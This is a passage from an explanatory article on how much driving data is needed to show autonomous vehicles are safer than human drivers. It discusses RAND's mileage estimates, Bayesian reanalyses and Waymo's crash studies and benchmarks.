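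Fraade-Blanar and colleagues also separated lagging measures, such as crashes and deaths, from leading ones, such as traffic violations and "roadmanship," a combined measure of driving ability. Leading events happen more often, so a company can compare its vehicles with human drivers after far fewer miles. This partly fills a gap in the 2016 report, which listed other methods without saying what they should measure. But as with Hars's proposal to judge cars by their minor crashes, only data on serious harm can confirm that the leading measures predict it. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues accept that a demonstration can provide only limited evidence without hundreds of millions of miles.

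Uber also commissioned RAND's 2020 study *Safe Enough*, which examined how to decide whether a vehicle is acceptably safe. The study grouped approaches into measurements, processes (such as following technical standards), and thresholds (such as the performance of human drivers), and treated them as complementary. A UL 4600 safety case falls mostly under processes, though its indicators add measurements and thresholds.

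According to its preface, the 2018 framework builds on earlier RAND research. The framework is therefore the clearest case of the report's line of work reaching a developer, but the preface does not explain why Uber chose RAND.

### How much does a clean record add?

A safety case includes evidence gathered before any road test, and the 2016 calculation uses none of it. Strigini returned to the problem with colleagues at City, University of London and Heriot-Watt University. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) examines how much failure-free driving adds to a developer's existing confidence.

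An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible death rate, and an assessor who makes these up can introduce optimism without noticing. The team's method, conservative Bayesian inference, needs much less. The assessor states a probability θ that the true death rate is no higher than some engineering goal ε. Many distributions fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least confidence in the final claim. If nobody has died, the miles needed for 95% confidence that the death rate is below p come to approximately

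n = ln(19 × (1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

The 19 appears because 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1. Zhao and colleagues set p at the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and the goal, ε, at a hundredth of that. An assessor who is 90% confident beforehand that the vehicle meets the goal starts with odds of 9 to 1 and needs 69 million miles without a death, compared with 275 million in the 2016 report. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence needs 476 million.

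At even prior odds, the formula gives 273 million miles, almost the same as RAND's answer. RAND's confidence level describes how rarely an unsafe fleet would pass the test, while the Bayesian one describes how probable it is that this fleet is safe. Still, the match roughly shows how much prior trust would make the two answers agree.

The saving depends on whether the 90% prior confidence is justified. That is a lot of confidence to have that a vehicle is a hundred times safer than human drivers before it has driven on a road. With 95% prior confidence, the formula requires no driving at all. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the confidence might come from a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop. The system would not use machine learning, so engineers could verify it by conventional means. The saving also disappears once people die. To show a death rate 20% below the human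 one after 43 deaths, their method needs 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion for RAND's.

### Do the miles survive a software update?

In December 2025 Ladkin posted a link to the 2016 paper on a mailing list for safety engineers and asked for comments. Koopman called the paper dated, repeating his point about software updates and adding that changes in the vehicle's surroundings can also make old mileage weaker evidence. Ladkin saw nothing dated in the questions or the arithmetic, and Strigini thought the conclusion was right. Strigini agreed that the assumption of an unchanging vehicle is normally wrong, but defended it as a best case, because a company that cannot support its safety claim with every mile counted could not support it with fewer.

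Les Chambers, a systems engineer, took the strictest view, arguing that changing one line of code, or one parameter in a neural network, voids any claim based on safe operating hours. If a company updates its software weekly, the report's fleet of 100 cars would drive only about 420,000 miles per version, too few to show that even its crash rate is no worse than that of human drivers. A fleet of 10,000 would drive 42 million miles, enough to show this for crashes and injuries but not for deaths.

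The 2020 reanalysis is less absolute. How many of the old miles count depends on how well the developer can justify its confidence that the new version is no more deadly. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, under the same assumptions as before. A developer that is 99% confident needs about 19 million further miles, while one that is only 80% confident needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed in the first place. The same figures apply to moving an unchanged car to a new city. Chambers is right that a small edit is not automatically safe.

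Derek Jones, another member of the list, thought the report's 400-year estimate was "just silly." He calculated that 100,000 cars driven an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini replied that such a fleet would already be in mass use, too late for the decision the report was about. He noted that airline statistics show most large airliners have turned out to be safe, but a regulator certifying a new type has to judge whether it will be an exception.

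## How did Waymo and other companies answer the mileage problem?

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project and became a company in 2016, launched a driverless service for the public in Phoenix in 2020 without waiting for hundreds of millions of miles. Its cars had by then driven about 20 million miles on public roads, only 74,000 of them without a human driver. Human drivers would cause about 0.2 deaths in 20 million miles. Waymo based the decision to launch on simulation, track tests and supervised driving, and later checked it against crash data.

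### The evidence before release

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith et al., 2020) describes how the company judged readiness. A footnote to its mileage total cites *Driving to Safety* for its estimate of the miles needed and its support for methods such as simulation. The paper also cites *The Enemy of Good* on the deaths that delay could cause. Waymo's engineers therefore knew RAND's argument, but the footnote does not show that it changed their methods, and Google was already simulating millions of miles a day before *Driving to Safety* came out. Laura Fraade-Blanar, lead author of RAND's 2018 framework, later co-wrote Waymo's 2023 paper on its safety case and its study of human crash rates.

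Waymo's 2017 safety report was the first from any developer of autonomous vehicles, and its 2020 paper describes its software testing in more detail. In one program, Waymo runs the software through thousands of simulated emergencies that require immediate braking or steering, many of them modeled on crash databases and recordings of ordinary driving. Engineers compare the software with a simulated human whose reaction time and braking are based on the same kind of recordings. Waymo now describes its reference driver as "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict," or NIEON. This is a stricter standard than the average across all drivers, including those who are drunk or looking at a phone. But the scenarios and pass marks are proprietary, so outsiders cannot tell how hard the test is.

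Waymo's researchers also reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with their software in place of each driver in turn. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The method provides evidence about deaths without any road miles, but it cannot reveal crashes that only the software would cause, because the sample contains only crashes that humans had.

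Waymo combines this evidence in a safety case, which it described in 2023, to argue that its system poses no unreasonable risk. The company breaks down the possible hazards, sets acceptance criteria for them, and assesses each new software release before it goes on the road. It later uses crash data to check the predictions made in this process.

### What simulated miles can and cannot show

Waymo simulates deployment in two ways. In one, engineers replay old driving logs with new software in control, which is fast and cheap. In the other, the software drives a real car with an operator at the wheel, and engineers simulate only the few seconds after the operator takes over.

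*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) applied the second method to 6.1 million supervised miles driven around Phoenix in 2019, and added 65,000 driverless miles. It counted 47 contacts with other road users, 18 real and 29 simulated. Eight of the contacts, five of them simulated, were severe enough to set off an airbag.

One simulated crash shows how much the results depend on assumptions about other drivers. A car was coming the wrong way down the road at night, and the operator of the Waymo vehicle took over. In a simulation of what would have happened otherwise, the Waymo vehicle braked to a stop and the other car hit it at 29 mph. The engineers had assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to swerve. If they had assumed a more alert driver, the simulation might not have produced a crash. The error can also go the other way, since a simulated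 near miss could have been a collision if the other driver was distracted.

A fleet's failure rate depends on how often its cars meet dangerous situations and how often they fail in them. Simulation is good at estimating how often the cars fail, because engineers can run the same situation thousands of times with small variations. But companies need real-world data to estimate how often the cars meet those situations, so they cannot enter a billion simulated miles into Kalra and Paddock's formulas as if their cars had driven them. Webb and colleagues likewise thought that neither simulation nor road driving alone could support a confident decision.

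Schwall and colleagues cite the 2016 report when they discuss human crash rates as a benchmark. They also accept its main point and state that 6.1 million miles are too few to draw meaningful conclusions about severe crashes.

### Tesla's fleet and Mobileye's rules

Unlike Waymo, Tesla had a large fleet of cars that customers were already driving. It planned to run its software in these cars without letting it control them, a method called shadow mode, and look for places where the human driver did something different. Kalra told the House that nobody had validated this method. She also noted that it spared the public undue risk but might be expensive, and that developers without a fleet of ordinary cars on the road could not use it. Shadow mode has the same difficulty as Waymo's simulations, because once the software and the driver disagree, someone has to model what would have happened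 if the software had been driving.

In July 2016, Elon Musk wrote that he expected regulators worldwide to require about 6 billion miles of driving. That is close to RAND's estimate of 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement in the death rate, but Musk did not say where his number came from. The two figures also aren't directly comparable, because Tesla's customers were supervising the software. Their miles tested the driver and the software together, so a good record could be due largely to the driver.

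Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, tried to avoid the mileage problem. Its 2017 model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, defines careful driving with mathematical rules. For example, a car must stay far enough behind the car ahead to stop in time if that car brakes as hard as possible. The required distance depends on both cars' speeds, the response time and the assumed braking rates. If every car obeyed the rules, no two would collide, and a car that obeys them should never be to blame for a collision. The proof of this covers only the car's decisions, however, so a car that fails to detect a pedestrian can obey every rule and still hit her.

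Webb and colleagues, without naming Mobileye, object that models of this kind require people to agree on input values for a wide range of traffic situations. They also object that some of the models deal mainly with avoiding fault, instead of avoiding the crash, when another driver behaves badly.

### The crash studies

Once its cars were driving without operators, Waymo could count real crashes. Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023) reports that the company passed one million miles with no human at the wheel in January 2023. The cars had 20 contacts of any kind over that distance. A later Waymo study counted 11 of these as reportable crashes and listed no injuries among them. Even at Phoenix's relatively low rate, human drivers would have had about 1.8 injury crashes over the same distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would still have had about a 16% chance of having no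 injury crashes, so the record was encouraging but weak evidence that Waymo's cars were safer.

In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (2023), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues compared the crashes that Waymo had to report to NHTSA over 7.1 million miles with police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same counties. They raised the human injury rate because people fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police. They cite Kalra and Paddock twice to explain why they had too few miles to compare deaths, serious injuries or airbag deployments. This is the most substantial use of the 2016 report in Waymo's research, because the report helped determine which results the company would test.

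A study of 56.7 million Waymo miles broke the results down by type of crash and weighted the human rates toward the neighborhoods where Waymo drives most. Among its main results was a 92% reduction in pedestrian crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re also compared liability claims, which roughly indicate who was responsible for a crash.

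The first study in the series from outside Waymo is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers. IIHS researchers reviewed 736 crashes that several companies reported from 2021 to 2024 and judged that only 22% were serious enough for an ordinary driver to report to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these.

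| Driverless miles | Source | Waymo compared with human drivers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.8 million | Waymo and Swiss Re | 76% fewer property-damage claims, no bodily-injury claims |
| 7.1 million | Kusano and colleagues | 55% fewer police-reported crashes, 85% fewer injury crashes |
| 25.3 million | Waymo and Swiss Re | 88% fewer property-damage claims, 92% fewer bodily-injury claims |
| About 50 million | IIHS | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes, 81% fewer injury crashes |
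| 56.7 million | Waymo, as reported by eWeek | 85% fewer suspected serious injuries |
| 271.3 million | Waymo | 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death |

The last row covers data through June 2026, which Waymo published that September. It implies about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 1,024, and 3 crashes with serious injury or death where they would have had 58. The early result was based on 3 injury crashes against an expected 20, with a confidence interval from a 51% to a 98% reduction. The estimate has barely changed since then, with nearly forty times as many miles driven.

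So far, these numbers also seem to support Hars's argument, at least for Waymo, that minor crashes can indicate the risk of severe ones. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's serious crashes are down by more than its injury crashes as a whole, although Waymo reports minor injuries more completely than people do, which exaggerates the difference. But the mix of crashes is very different, so a single ratio of minor to fatal crashes taken from human drivers would not fit this fleet. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections are down 96%, while rear-end injury crashes are down only 48%.

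### Are the human benchmarks fair?

Mary Cummings, who had criticized Google's mileage at the 2016 Senate hearing, compared Waymo's crashes in California with the national rate of police-reported crashes and concluded that Waymo's rate was four times higher. Kusano and colleagues rightly answer that federal rules made Waymo report even trivial damage, while people call the police mainly about worse crashes. After they tried to correct for this mismatch, Waymo's crash rate in San Francisco was still 57% higher than the human benchmark for crashes of any severity, though the difference was not statistically significant. They treated the results for minor crashes as inconclusive. The evidence that Waymo was safer came from police-reported and injury crashes.

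The results also depend on which human drivers are used for comparison. Waymo includes everyone on the road, even drunk drivers and people in old cars, because it wants to measure the effect of replacing current driving. A passenger choosing between Waymo and a taxi might prefer a comparison with professional drivers. Chen and Shladover attempted one for San Francisco and found 14.1 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 15.5 for human ride-hailing drivers, but with under a million Waymo miles, they ran no statistical test. Swiss Re partly addressed the concern about vehicle age by comparing Waymo with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and Waymo still had 90% fewer bodily-injury claims.

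Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury count without any improvement in driving, because they have nobody inside to hurt. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes with an airbag deployment are also down 82%. That is a good answer, and the 93% drop in crashes that injure pedestrians supports it.

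The IIHS result is the best check on Waymo's own analysis. IIHS researchers classified the crashes themselves and found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, close to Waymo's 82%, but they had to rely on mileage that Waymo discloses voluntarily. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues report in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that no other company had published enough data for a rigorous comparison by December 2025. The results therefore apply to Waymo and are little evidence about autonomous vehicles in general.

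Waymo pools data from every software version since it began driving without operators. It defends this as normal in safety research and notes that splitting the data would weaken the statistics. The total is a fair measure of the service's record so far, but weaker evidence about the latest version.

### What 271 million miles can prove

Kalra and Paddock's formula breaks down for fleets as safe as Waymo's appears to be, because they have too few failures. An exact calculation uses the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. If a fleet should have m failures on average over some distance, the chance that it has c or fewer is

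P(c or fewer) = e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2 + … + m^c/c!)

A test that allows up to c failures can show with 95% confidence that a fleet is safer than human drivers only if it is long enough that a fleet no safer than they are would pass at most 5% of the time. The next table applies this rule to the benchmarks in "Driving to Safety", which are 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. The last column gives the test's statistical power, which is the chance that a fleet 80% safer than human drivers would pass.

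| Failures allowed | Failures expected from human drivers | Miles for deaths | Miles for injuries | Power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.0 | 275 million | 3.9 million | 55% |
| 1 | 4.7 | 435 million | 6.2 million | 75% |
| 2 | 6.3 | 578 million | 8.2 million | 87% |

A test with 80% power has to allow two failures, which requires 8.2 million miles for injuries and 578 million for deaths. Waymo's results fit these figures well. Its injury result was already statistically significant at 7.1 million miles, and at 271.3 million the company says it still has too few miles to test deaths separately.

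Human drivers would have caused 2.96 deaths over 271.3 million miles at the report's rate. An equally dangerous fleet would have had no deaths 5.2% of the time, so even a record of no deaths would have fallen just short of 95% confidence. The national rate has since risen to 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024, according to Scanlon and colleagues, and a record of no deaths would have reached 95% confidence against that rate.

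Waymo's record includes deaths if every fatal crash involving its cars is counted. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. That September, in Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and died after another vehicle struck him. Waymo's published figures imply three crashes with serious injury or death through June 2026, so at most one other crash in its count can have been fatal. The company leaves a crash out of this category if it cannot obtain the police report.

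It seems unfair to blame Waymo for either crash, but excluding them would bias the comparison unless the human benchmark also excluded drivers hit by someone else. Another problem is that the national death rate counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash. If two cars collide and one person dies, both cars were in a fatal crash, but the national rate counts one death over the miles both cars drove. Counting every death in a crash involving a Waymo car against Waymo therefore holds it to a harsher standard than human drivers.

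A fairer benchmark is how often human-driven cars are involved in fatal crashes, whoever is at fault. Kusano and colleagues give a rate of 22.3 per billion miles for passenger vehicles on American surface streets, or about 6 over Waymo's distance. A fleet no safer than that would have been in two or fewer fatal crashes only 6% of the time, which is close to statistical significance. The chance of three or fewer is 15%. If two deaths are instead compared with the national death rate in the 2016 report, the chance is 43%, and the record gives almost no evidence that Waymo is safer. The conclusion about deaths therefore still depends mainly on the benchmark, and even the fairer one is a national average that may not fit Waymo's cities.

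Waymo may soon have driven enough miles to meet the 95% standard for fatal crashes. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million miles through March, and the fleet was adding about 50 million a quarter, over twice what the 100 test cars in "Driving to Safety" would drive in a year. On the fairer benchmark, the fleet would meet the standard at 282 million miles with two fatal crashes, or at 348 million with three. At that pace, Waymo would have reached the first distance in July 2026 and the second in November. Any further fatal crash would raise the required mileage again, and repeating the test after every data release increases the chance of passing by luck.
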